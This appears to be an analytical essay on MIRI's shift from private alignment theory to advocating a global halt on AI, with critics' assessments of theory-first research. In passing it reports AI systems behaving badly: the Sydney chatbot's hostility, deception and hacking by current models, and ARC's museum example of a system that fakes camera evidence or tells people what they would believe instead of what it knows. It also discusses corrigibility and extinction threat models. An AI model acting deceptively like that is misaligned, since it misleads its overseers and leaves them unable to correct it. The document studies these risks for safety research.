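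This answer is consistent, but it reduces what a halt could achieve. If a halt lasts ten years and nobody learns anything about alignment or about enhancing people's minds, developers will face the same danger when it ends. A halt is much more valuable if somebody is doing useful work during it, and by MIRI's own account few people were doing such work.

Another reader had drafted an open letter against the closure, but decided not to publish it after talking to the team and concluding that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and choose their own direction. The reader had spent several weeks helping to look for a sponsor, and expected to find one for most of the team.

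MIRI does not seem to have announced an end to its nondisclosed-by-default policy, which it adopted in November 2018 and did not mention in the 2024 update. In September 2023, Kwa's team still needed Soares's permission to share his ideas. After leaving MIRI in 2024, Demski hoped to write more in public and hold research calls that anyone could watch. By then the policy covered little of MIRI's work, because its new staff wrote papers and articles for outside readers. The results of the 2017 programme remain private.

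### The technical governance team

MIRI did start one new research group, a team to study the technical side of regulation, which Stewart (2024) announced in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*. It began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett, a former member of Kwa's team, and MIRI hoped it would have five to eight people by the end of the year. The group was close to part of what Thiergart had asked for.

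The team has mainly studied whether an international halt could work. One problem is that a government is unlikely to stop its own companies if it can't tell whether a rival has done the same. Training the most capable models takes a lot of computing power, so the team asked whether inspectors could monitor the computing power used for it. It has since begun to study more specific steps, such as tamper-proof ways to check what chips are doing and laws that would require them.

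In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement meant to stop dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using today's safe applications. In a separate paper, the team compared four ways the world might govern AI and judged that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. MIRI had been calling for a halt for two years, so its staff's judgement is not independent support for one. But anyone can read the draft and look for loopholes, which nobody outside MIRI could do with the 2017 programme.

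MIRI (2025) reported that by the end of 2025 it was spending more time with policymakers in Washington, and that Bourgon had just testified to the Canadian House of Commons. The governance team also wanted to train other people, and *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) offered $1,200 a week for an eight-week programme.

### The book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They call this the default outcome but say people can still prevent it, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. The book is more hopeful than the "Death With Dignity" post because they now thought it was worth asking the world to stop, though they had not become more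 optimistic about alignment.

MIRI organised its communications team in 2025 around the single goal of successfully launching the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It became a *New York Times* bestseller, and its supporters ranged from Bengio to the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). By June 2026 it was available in seven other languages. Some reviewers were unconvinced, including Clara Collier, who thought the book repeated old arguments without updating them for modern neural networks.

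MIRI said several members of Congress had told it that the book affected their thinking. It also said its conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier. Outsiders can't check these private conversations, and MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. MIRI had spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book had earned.

### The 2025 fundraiser

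In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and have $10 million left, and it wanted enough to cover two years of spending. It did not know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund public argument (MIRI, 2025).

The fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. It was still the organization's most successful fundraiser, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Two much larger gifts followed early in 2026, one from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

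| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| About 350 donors in the fundraiser | $1.8 million |
| Matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million |

Of the roughly 350 donors, 155 had given to MIRI before, and they provided 62% of the individual donations. A good number of past supporters therefore accepted the new strategy, though MIRI did not say how many had stopped giving. With the two later gifts, MIRI had roughly tripled its reserves.

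### The dispute over past projects

Some potential donors wanted to know what MIRI had done with earlier donations. A reader had already complained that its 2024 end-of-year update gave barely any detail about the year's work. A member of the communications team admitted this and said readers could reasonably wait for a proper request for funds the following year.

When the request came, another reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and spending over several years. If some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still say roughly what kind each was, how many hours went into it, whether it was still running and whether it had produced anything.

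Sabien, answering as an employee, said MIRI had no such list because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one exhaustively. He said some donors were happy to fund that kind of work, but he thought those who wanted a specific, predictable result should give MIRI less of their money. He denied that secrecy was the reason for not having a list.

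The reader pointed out that other charities also run very different projects from year to year and still explain which ones worked. They asked which of MIRI's failures had been reasonable bets, and what its record implied about future projects. Sabien named agent foundations and the book as clear successes, and the 2020–21 research push as a good bet that had failed. He said projects needed someone with a clear vision in charge, and that small, well-defined ones succeeded more often. But he could not offer a comparison to help outsiders judge MIRI's next plans, because MIRI intended to do things it had never tried before.

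He also said that MIRI's staff were fairly well calibrated about their projects' chances. If so, about three in ten projects they give a 30% chance should succeed. MIRI could let donors check this, without describing any dangerous ideas, by publishing a list of past projects, the odds its staff gave each one at the start, and whether it worked. Without such a list, donors can't tell a series of sensible long shots from a series of bad decisions, since most projects fail in both cases.

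MIRI had little financial reason to give way, because Moskovitz and the anonymous donor provided about four-fifths of the money it raised that winter. They may also have known more about its work than the forum's readers did.

### MIRI in 2026

MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, roughly as much as it had spent when its research team was largest. It budgeted $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. Research now mostly meant governance, though MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research. Its communications team had about seven full-time staff at the end of 2025, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and it planned to hire more.

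MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a service that publishes daily AI news and commentary. The service also covers jobs, robots and privacy, because MIRI hopes that people who come for these subjects will become more willing to consider its views on extinction. The governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference that summer. In an article for *The Hill*, a Washington political newspaper, MIRI called for a global halt led by the United States.

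On its website, MIRI says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved alignment. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025) does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and says MIRI would be moderately surprised if this took another two decades.

In October 2026 Soares put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 50%, according to Life.ru's *Шансы пережить эпоху ИИ — меньше 50%?*, a Russian summary of a *Business Insider* report. He had not paid into his pension for a decade. He did not think extinction was inevitable, however, and wanted governments to stop the training of the most powerful general systems but let developers keep building AI for specific tasks, such as finding cancer treatments and making self-driving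 cars safer.

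## What other researchers concluded about theory-first work

You learn more from a failure if you expected a success. Suppose that, before hearing anything about MIRI, you think there is a 50% chance that theory-first work can solve alignment in time. If it can't, every team that tries will fail, but even if it can, one small team might have only a 10% chance of succeeding.

Imagine 100 equally likely worlds. In 50 of them the approach can't work, and MIRI fails in all 50. In the other 50 it can work, but MIRI still fails in 45. MIRI therefore fails in 95 worlds, and the approach can work in 45 of those, so learning that MIRI failed lowers your estimate that the approach can work from 50% to about 47%. If you had given the team a 60% chance of succeeding where the approach can work, it would have failed in only 20 of those 50 worlds, and your estimate would drop to 20 in 70, or about 29%.

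| Team's chance of success if the approach can work | Failures in the 50 promising worlds | Failures in the 50 hopeless worlds | New estimate for the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 30% | 35 | 50 | 41% |
| 60% | 20 | 50 | 29% |

Two people can therefore agree on everything that happened and still draw different lessons. Someone who thought Yudkowsky and Soares would probably solve the problem should have lost a lot of confidence in the approach, while a person who always considered MIRI a long shot has hardly any reason to change their mind.

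The calculation also wrongly treats the 2017 programme as a fair sample of theory-first work. MIRI was trying to replace gradient descent, but theorists might instead succeed through agent foundations or by explaining how trained networks work. If you think a successful theory has only a one-in-three chance of coming from a replacement for gradient descent, the team's 60% becomes 20%, and its failure lowers your estimate only to 44%.

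Soares could not say whether to blame poor execution, a hard subject or a flawed theory, and each explanation would justify a different change in your estimate that the approach can work. If you learned that the programmers had wasted three years on a bad design, you would return to about 50%, because a bad design would fail whether or not the approach can work. If you saw a proof that no understandable method can match gradient descent, you would give up on replacing gradient descent, but you could still hope for a theory of the networks it produces. MIRI kept the work private, so outsiders have to average over these possibilities.

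### An outside judgement from 2016

Experts had examined MIRI's older theoretical work before the new programme began. In 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI, MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months for review. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker that provided about two-thirds of MIRI's donations in 2020. Four of the results concerned probabilities for mathematical claims that take too much computation to check, which is also the subject of logical induction. The fifth concerned programs that reason about programs like themselves.

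Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an extra recruit would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have worked on, since he was one of its four technical advisers. The others were Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Eight outside academics also wrote reviews, and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

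The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Its outside reviewer suggested that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If that was right, their reaction is weak evidence against the research. A MIRI staff member also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had left out the only paper MIRI sent that was aimed at an academic audience.

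The advisers' view of the agenda's relevance depended less on the quality of particular papers. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning (the training of large neural networks) led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy called its overall verdict on relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable if someone pursued them well. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

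Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Despite its doubts, it gave something partly because it might be wrong, because MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail when few others were paying attention, and because it wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how the standard approaches could go wrong.

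In 2017 the officer who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety doubted the value of the part of MIRI's agenda that aims for a complete description of how an ideal system should reason and make decisions. He thought that if this theory matured and researchers did little other alignment work, there was about a 20% chance that it would significantly help people build aligned systems. He lowered this to around 10% because he preferred another approach, training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which would leave little for the theory to add if it worked.

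The officer knew of no case in which anyone had used such a complete theory to fix or design a real AI system. Soares had credited Solomonoff's theory of prediction with leading to practical techniques. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told the officer that a closely related theory inspired their work, but he thought MIRI needed more than inspiration.

He also noted that few AI researchers strongly supported the work. He did not treat this as decisive, because he thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant philosophical advance even though few philosophers supported it either. But he had met a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously and thought well of it, and he could not find similar support for the AI work.

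*MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, from the same period, explains part of the disagreement. MIRI was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless researchers developed new methods with a better theoretical basis than the machine learning of the time. Even if both sides agreed that the theory would not apply to trained networks, Open Philanthropy's advisers could conclude that it was not very useful, while MIRI could conclude that someone had to build a different kind of system.

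The 2017 programme tried to find a practical and understandable replacement for gradient descent. If it had succeeded, developers might have had systems that the theory described. The programme did not test agent foundations, but its failure closed off one way for agent foundations to become useful. Theorists now have to say something about trained networks, or hope that AGI comes from some other method or comes late.

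Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more money after an outstanding machine-learning researcher praised logical induction. When it awarded the $3.75 million grant, it said that its advisers' opinions and arguments, taken together, still left it sceptical. It had become more confident only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. This was a reasonable basis for a grant, but it also meant that Open Philanthropy expected the research to fail, so the failure of a related programme should not have changed its opinion much.

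### Conclusions that outlasted the technology

Other critics focused more on whether evidence could change MIRI's views than on whether its research had produced results. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier complained that MIRI's argument had stayed the same while AI changed completely.

In 2008 Yudkowsky was writing about AI systems that people would program by hand. He was very sceptical of neural networks for years, which he has since admitted was a mistake. He argued then that a system's values would change suddenly and drastically as it rewrote itself to become more intelligent. In the 2025 book, he and Soares warn that trained networks will have strange goals because engineers "grow" them instead of designing each part. Collier asked why the book spends so much time on how engineers build today's systems if superintelligence is dangerous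 however people build it.

Collier thought some facts about those systems pointed the other way. Developers train them on human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking. One of the book's examples of strange behaviour is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that became jealous and tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier replied that jealousy is hardly alien. She also objected that Yudkowsky and Soares used the bad behaviour as evidence without mentioning that developers have since made such open hostility very rare, though she agreed that the same techniques might not work on much more capable systems.

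Collier wanted to know what could have contradicted MIRI's theory. A good theory can survive a change of technology, as the law of conservation of energy did when engineers moved from steam engines to electric motors. But physicists had tested that law with measurements that could have contradicted it.

One reader of her review thought she had missed an important way that deep learning affected Yudkowsky's conclusions. His older worry was that a system would not keep its goals as it improved itself. Trained networks add another problem, which is that the system may never have had the intended goals. The reader said this had made Yudkowsky more pessimistic about alignment.

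That answers the charge that nothing changed, but if deep learning's success is bad news, its failure would have been good news ten years earlier. Someone who expects to become more pessimistic whichever kind of AI succeeds should already have been more pessimistic. A dated record of what Yudkowsky thought about each possibility would settle whether he reasoned this way.

Sabien gave a different answer in the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. He said that the choice between hand-written programs and deep learning was "never a crux" for Yudkowsky, who had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build AGI. The important questions, Sabien said, were how powerful the system was and how precisely people could set its goals. In his view, deep learning had only made the problem worse, because people understand trained networks less well than programs they have written.

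Sabien compared this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. Your guesses about its moves will probably be wrong, but you can still be confident that it will win. However, people are confident in Stockfish because it has already won a huge number of games. There is no similar record for superintelligence, so Yudkowsky's confidence has to come from the theory itself.

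Others in the discussion were not satisfied. One said Sabien was defending the mild claim that powerful AI is hard to make safe, rather than the book's claim that it will almost certainly kill everyone. The critic thought that getting from the first claim to the second requires details of how real systems work, since a system might, for example, have no goals of its own and remain a tool. Sabien denied that he had retreated to a weaker claim. He added that the behaviour of current systems was confirming what MIRI had said for years about deception, hacking and goals that only roughly match what their designers wanted.

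Those confirmations count for less if people who disagreed with MIRI expected them too. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano offered to settle the matter with forecasts. He argued that if twenty years of evidence supported Yudkowsky's way of thinking, people who shared it should predict new events better than people who didn't. He was willing to forecast any questions Yudkowsky chose, and expected Yudkowsky to do slightly worse. He thought a theorist's intuitions could have value, as a mathematician's can about a theorem, but two mathematicians whose intuitions disagree have to look for a proof.

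In her review, Collier also challenged a premise behind doing theory first, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. She thought their claim depended on AI becoming superhuman suddenly, because otherwise people could learn from a series of slightly weaker systems. Yudkowsky told her his arguments did not depend on a sudden jump.

The reply post *Contra Collier on IABIED* called her review disappointing. In its comments, Collier appears to have answered that gradual progress would not guarantee safety, but that the book had not dealt properly with a strong argument that it *might* be enough. She suspected that the real disagreement was over whether gradual progress gives people more than one try. If it does, engineers can discover many problems by building things and have less need for a theory in advance. If the first encounter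 with a system that can defeat them is still decisive, as Yudkowsky thinks, the case for theory holds even when progress is gradual.

### How few people have tried

The commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update who compared alignment to the search for the ether drew almost the opposite lesson to MIRI. They thought someone might solve alignment, or at least clear up much of the confusion around it, within ten years. They argued that only about 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, so the failure of those attempts was not overwhelming evidence of doom.

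The same kind of calculation supports this. Suppose 15 people have tried an approach, and each had a 2% chance of success if the approach can work. Even if it can work, all 15 would fail about 74% of the time, so their failure lowers a 50% estimate that it can work only to 42%. If many of them shared the same assumptions, so that their work amounts to three separate attempts, the estimate falls only to 48.5%.

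But these numbers are not very encouraging for theorists either. If each person has a 2% chance of success, about 35 people would have to work independently to have an even chance that at least one succeeds. The organisations devoted to agent foundations had eight full-time staff in 2025. Theory-first work could therefore be sound and still fail for lack of people.

The commenter admired Yudkowsky's early philosophical writing but suspected that some of its basic assumptions were wrong. They worried that MIRI had mistaken the limits of its own ideas for the limits of what anyone could do. They wanted more people to develop their own approaches to the problem, and feared that the move towards policy and established research agendas would leave too few resources for this.

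The commenter also argued that progress in ideas is often invisible until it is nearly complete. To most people, a theorist seems to be doing "some weird thing over there" until one piece of work makes the idea clear to everybody. They gave Newton, Darwin and Einstein as examples. If this is right, the lack of visible progress before 2020 is weak evidence about how close anyone was.

These three succeeded, so we can't infer from them how often an isolated theorist with a strange idea turns out to be right. They also had a lot of evidence to explain. Newton had records of the planets' positions, and Darwin had fossils and thousands of specimens. Alignment theorists in 2013 had no AI systems that resembled the ones they were worried about. They now have large trained networks to study, and if they are willing to learn from them, new theoretical work could be more productive than MIRI's was.

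### Whether alignment is hard for everyone

In 2024 MIRI wrote that the whole field, itself included, had made little progress relative to what was needed. It thought most other researchers were either working on questions unrelated to the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away.

One team's failure can reasonably lower your hopes for a quite different team. In another invented example, alignment is equally likely to be manageable or extremely hard, and any serious approach has a 30% chance of success if it is manageable and a 1% chance if it is extremely hard. Prosaic research therefore starts with a 15.5% chance of success. After MIRI fails, the probability that alignment is extremely hard rises from 50% to 59%, and prosaic research's chance of success falls to 13%, even though nobody has learned anything about prosaic methods.

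Christiano objected to inferring the difficulty of alignment from MIRI's experience. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he noted that society had spent very little total effort on alignment. He also thought MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. In the example, this means MIRI's chance of success was below 30%, even if alignment is manageable. If its chance was 3%, its failure raises the probability that alignment is extremely hard only to 50.5%, and prosaic research keeps nearly all of its original chance.

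Christiano applied this to corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky considered the idea unworkable after MIRI had tried and failed to find a "coherent formula" for it. Christiano replied that MIRI's failure was not much evidence of that. He thought that nobody yet knew how hard alignment was, and that people might well fail even if it turned out to be easy.

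Christiano stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them, including his low opinion of MIRI's abilities. The 2016 review gives him some support, since it compared MIRI to an unsupervised student, but its external reviewers did not see logical induction, MIRI's best result. Christiano also conceded that researchers in other fields usually choose problems that look just within reach, whereas people chose alignment because it is important, and nobody made sure that it could be solved. This complicates the comparison with established fields, which owe some of their success to their choice of problems.

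Yudkowsky often describes what real scientific progress looks like and says that other alignment researchers are not making any. Christiano thought these opinions did not rest on research experience or a good knowledge of the history of science. He mentioned Yudkowsky's predictions that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson, a particle they found in 2012, and that real AI would come from a small group rather than a large industry.

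The prediction about small groups is closely connected to MIRI's strategy. If a few people with the right idea could build AGI, a few people with a better idea might build a safe one first. But if AGI comes from a large industry that has spent years improving neural networks, a small institute with a different method has much more to catch up on. Even with the right theory, MIRI might find nobody able to use it.

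Christiano still saw a need for theory. He wrote that people usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what breaks, but that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He thought customers and accidents wouldn't force them to solve it in time, so researchers would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for the biggest questions. He also expected researchers to learn a great deal from experiments.

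A researcher who had debated Yudkowsky made a related criticism in the comments. He thought Yudkowsky's intuitions about the broad direction of progress were excellent but too abstract to include the details a solution would probably depend on. He wanted people who found the intuitions convincing to develop them with small models, or to break ideas such as goal-directed planning into parts. This would still be theoretical work, but other people could examine it.

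According to one later assessment of the dispute, most safety researchers at AI companies were closer to Christiano's position, while people in agent foundations were closer to Yudkowsky's. Companies hire people who want to work on their systems, so the majority view among their staff is not independent evidence about whether theory can succeed.

### What a small team could do with an answer

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai argued that MIRI's plan, around 2013, to build a world-changing "Friendly AI" would have been bad even if the technical problem of alignment had turned out to be easy. Dai had been debating Yudkowsky since at least 2004.

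Readers disagreed about whether MIRI had planned to build such a system itself. One, who had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade, remembered them trying to solve the technical problem, create a research field and improve the judgement of people who would make important decisions. Another quoted a video posted online in 2011, in which Yudkowsky says of building a friendly AI, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

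Dai's most relevant objection was that a small team could never be justifiably confident that it had found every serious problem with its own design. He argued that a careful team would therefore decide not to switch the system on, making the project pointless, and that a team that switched it on anyway would be reckless.

This is a stronger objection to secret research than to theory. Mathematical arguments are among the easier things for strangers to check, once they can read them. Thousands of people could have looked for mistakes in a published replacement for gradient descent, but under the 2018 policy only MIRI's staff and people it trusted could do so. Even if the research had succeeded completely, MIRI would have had to either publish ideas it considered dangerous or ask everyone else to take its word that the work was correct.

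Dai also objected that MIRI was relying on new and disputed ideas in ethics, that success would have given a small group enormous power, and that most people would not have agreed to this if they had known about it. He thought the plan had encouraged others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

A commenter, partly playing devil's advocate, replied that any project to build superintelligence would have most of these faults. An international laboratory might follow better procedures, but it would still overlook hidden problems and put a few people in a position to seize power. The commenter argued that showing MIRI's plan was terrible is not enough, because its supporters could agree and say that the other plans were worse. The commenter also doubted that MIRI's own project had sped up the race much, because DeepMind used quite different methods and its founders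 probably expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful.

Dai's alternative was to delay AI and make people more intelligent in the meantime, for example by choosing embryos with the best genetic prospects. Soares and Yudkowsky now hold a similar view. The commenter pointed out that most of today's geniuses do not work on alignment and that, as a group, they have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. More geniuses might speed up both and leave the world no safer. Enhancement helps only if something else, such as an enforced halt, keeps the new geniuses from working on capabilities.

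A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* quoted Carl Shulman, who had argued about 14 years earlier that one reason to organise a small team was that it could actually stop. It could set a very high standard of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. The commenter thought MIRI had done this when it gave up its secret research.

MIRI deserves some credit for stopping, since many organisations would have continued while the money lasted. But Shulman was describing a team that refuses to use a design because it might be unsafe, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky stopped because the work was too slow and they had lost hope that it would succeed. Abandoning a project that isn't working is much easier than abandoning one that seems about to produce a superintelligence.

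### Theory after 2020

MIRI's theorists kept publishing during and after the failure of the private programme. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are meant to replace the usual model, in which one agent has fixed inputs and outputs and persists over time. You can think of a frame as a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is something the environment could do, and each entry is the world that results. If a driver and a passenger are finding their way through a city, you can treat the driver as the agent and the passenger as part of the environment, or treat the pair as a single agent. Both tables describe the same journey. Garrabrant studied how such descriptions are related, and was particularly interested in when one agent is part of another.

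A simplified example shows how Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism works. You know that a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time, but not what determines the frequency. Someone offers you a ticket for 45 cents that pays $1 on heads. An ordinary reasoner might settle on 50% and buy it, expecting to gain 5 cents. An infra-Bayesian reasoner considers the worst case in the range, where the ticket is worth only 40 cents, and declines. Because it prepares for the worst case, an infra-Bayesian reasoner can have guarantees about its performance without a correct model of everything around it.

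In its 2020 review, MIRI said infra-Bayesianism seemed to apply to an unusually wide range of problems, including decision theory and reasoning about mathematics. Kosoy hoped it would let researchers apply learning theory, the mathematical study of what a system can learn from data, to problems that had seemed incompatible with it. Infra-Bayesianism is closer to machine learning than most of the 2014 agenda was, though it still describes idealised learners.

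She and Appel also published a paper in the *Journal of Applied Logics* on estimating answers that take too much computation to calculate. Open Philanthropy's experts had given very mixed reviews to an earlier draft on the same subject. The paper's publication suggests that some of the older work was better than those reviews implied, at least as mathematics.

Demski chose as one of his main results of the year an argument against causal decision theory, the view that you should judge an action only by what it would cause. He argued that someone who follows this theory can accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. He called this a "large-ish" result for decision theory.

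All this was intellectual progress, and Sabien was probably right that agent foundations has influenced how people discuss agency. But MIRI had set itself a much higher standard than influencing discussion. Garrabrant, Kosoy and Demski produced definitions and theorems about idealised agents, and MIRI did not claim that a developer could use them to align a particular system.

Some people who preferred to avoid prosaic methods later changed direction. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes its writer's move to a different plan after three and a half years of mostly non-prosaic alignment research. The writer had studied Christiano's arguments closely but still did not understand how he could think the risk was so low when companies were racing each other. Like MIRI's leaders, the writer gave up one approach without becoming optimistic about its main rival.

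Christiano himself was doing theoretical research of another kind. When Filan (2021) interviewed him, he had moved from running OpenAI's language-model alignment team to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he worked on ways to align future machine-learning systems. He expected developers to train powerful systems with methods like today's, but he tried to identify how a training method could fail before anyone had built a system capable enough to fail in that way.

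ARC's best-known early report is about how to get an AI system to tell people what it knows. For example, an AI system might guard a museum. Its operators judge it by what the cameras show, so if a thief took a painting, the system could succeed by placing a photograph of the painting in front of a camera. The operators want to ask the system whether the painting is still there, so they train it on questions whose answers they already know, rewarding correct answers.

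The system might learn to report what it knows, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the cameras would say. Either would score perfectly in training. After the theft, a system that reports what it knows answers "no", while one that predicts the person's answer says "yes".

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano listed ten difficulties with this kind of training. If the operators make mistakes in their answers, a system can do better by copying the mistakes. Even if they make none, a system that understands the world already has a model of how people judge things, and reusing that model may be easier than translating its own knowledge into human terms. Developers might reward quick answers to favour honesty, but a system could instead learn to search for another program that gives the unwanted answers.

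Christiano considered the difficulties ARC had raised to be as serious as the technical ones in *AGI Ruin* and, if anything, more relevant to realistic plans. He thought roughly half of them were the same. So he shared Yudkowsky's view that people can find important problems by reasoning about systems that don't exist yet, but disagreed with him about whether that reasoning has to begin by replacing or fully explaining machine learning.

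ARC's theorists published their reasoning as they went, so an outsider could propose a training method and ARC could answer with a case in which the method would fail. MIRI could not have such exchanges about its private programme. But despite this openness, ARC still had no solution by mid-2022. Christiano wrote that most known methods could not get beyond questions that people could answer with much more computing power, and that it was very hard even to design a training game in which no strategy does better than honesty.
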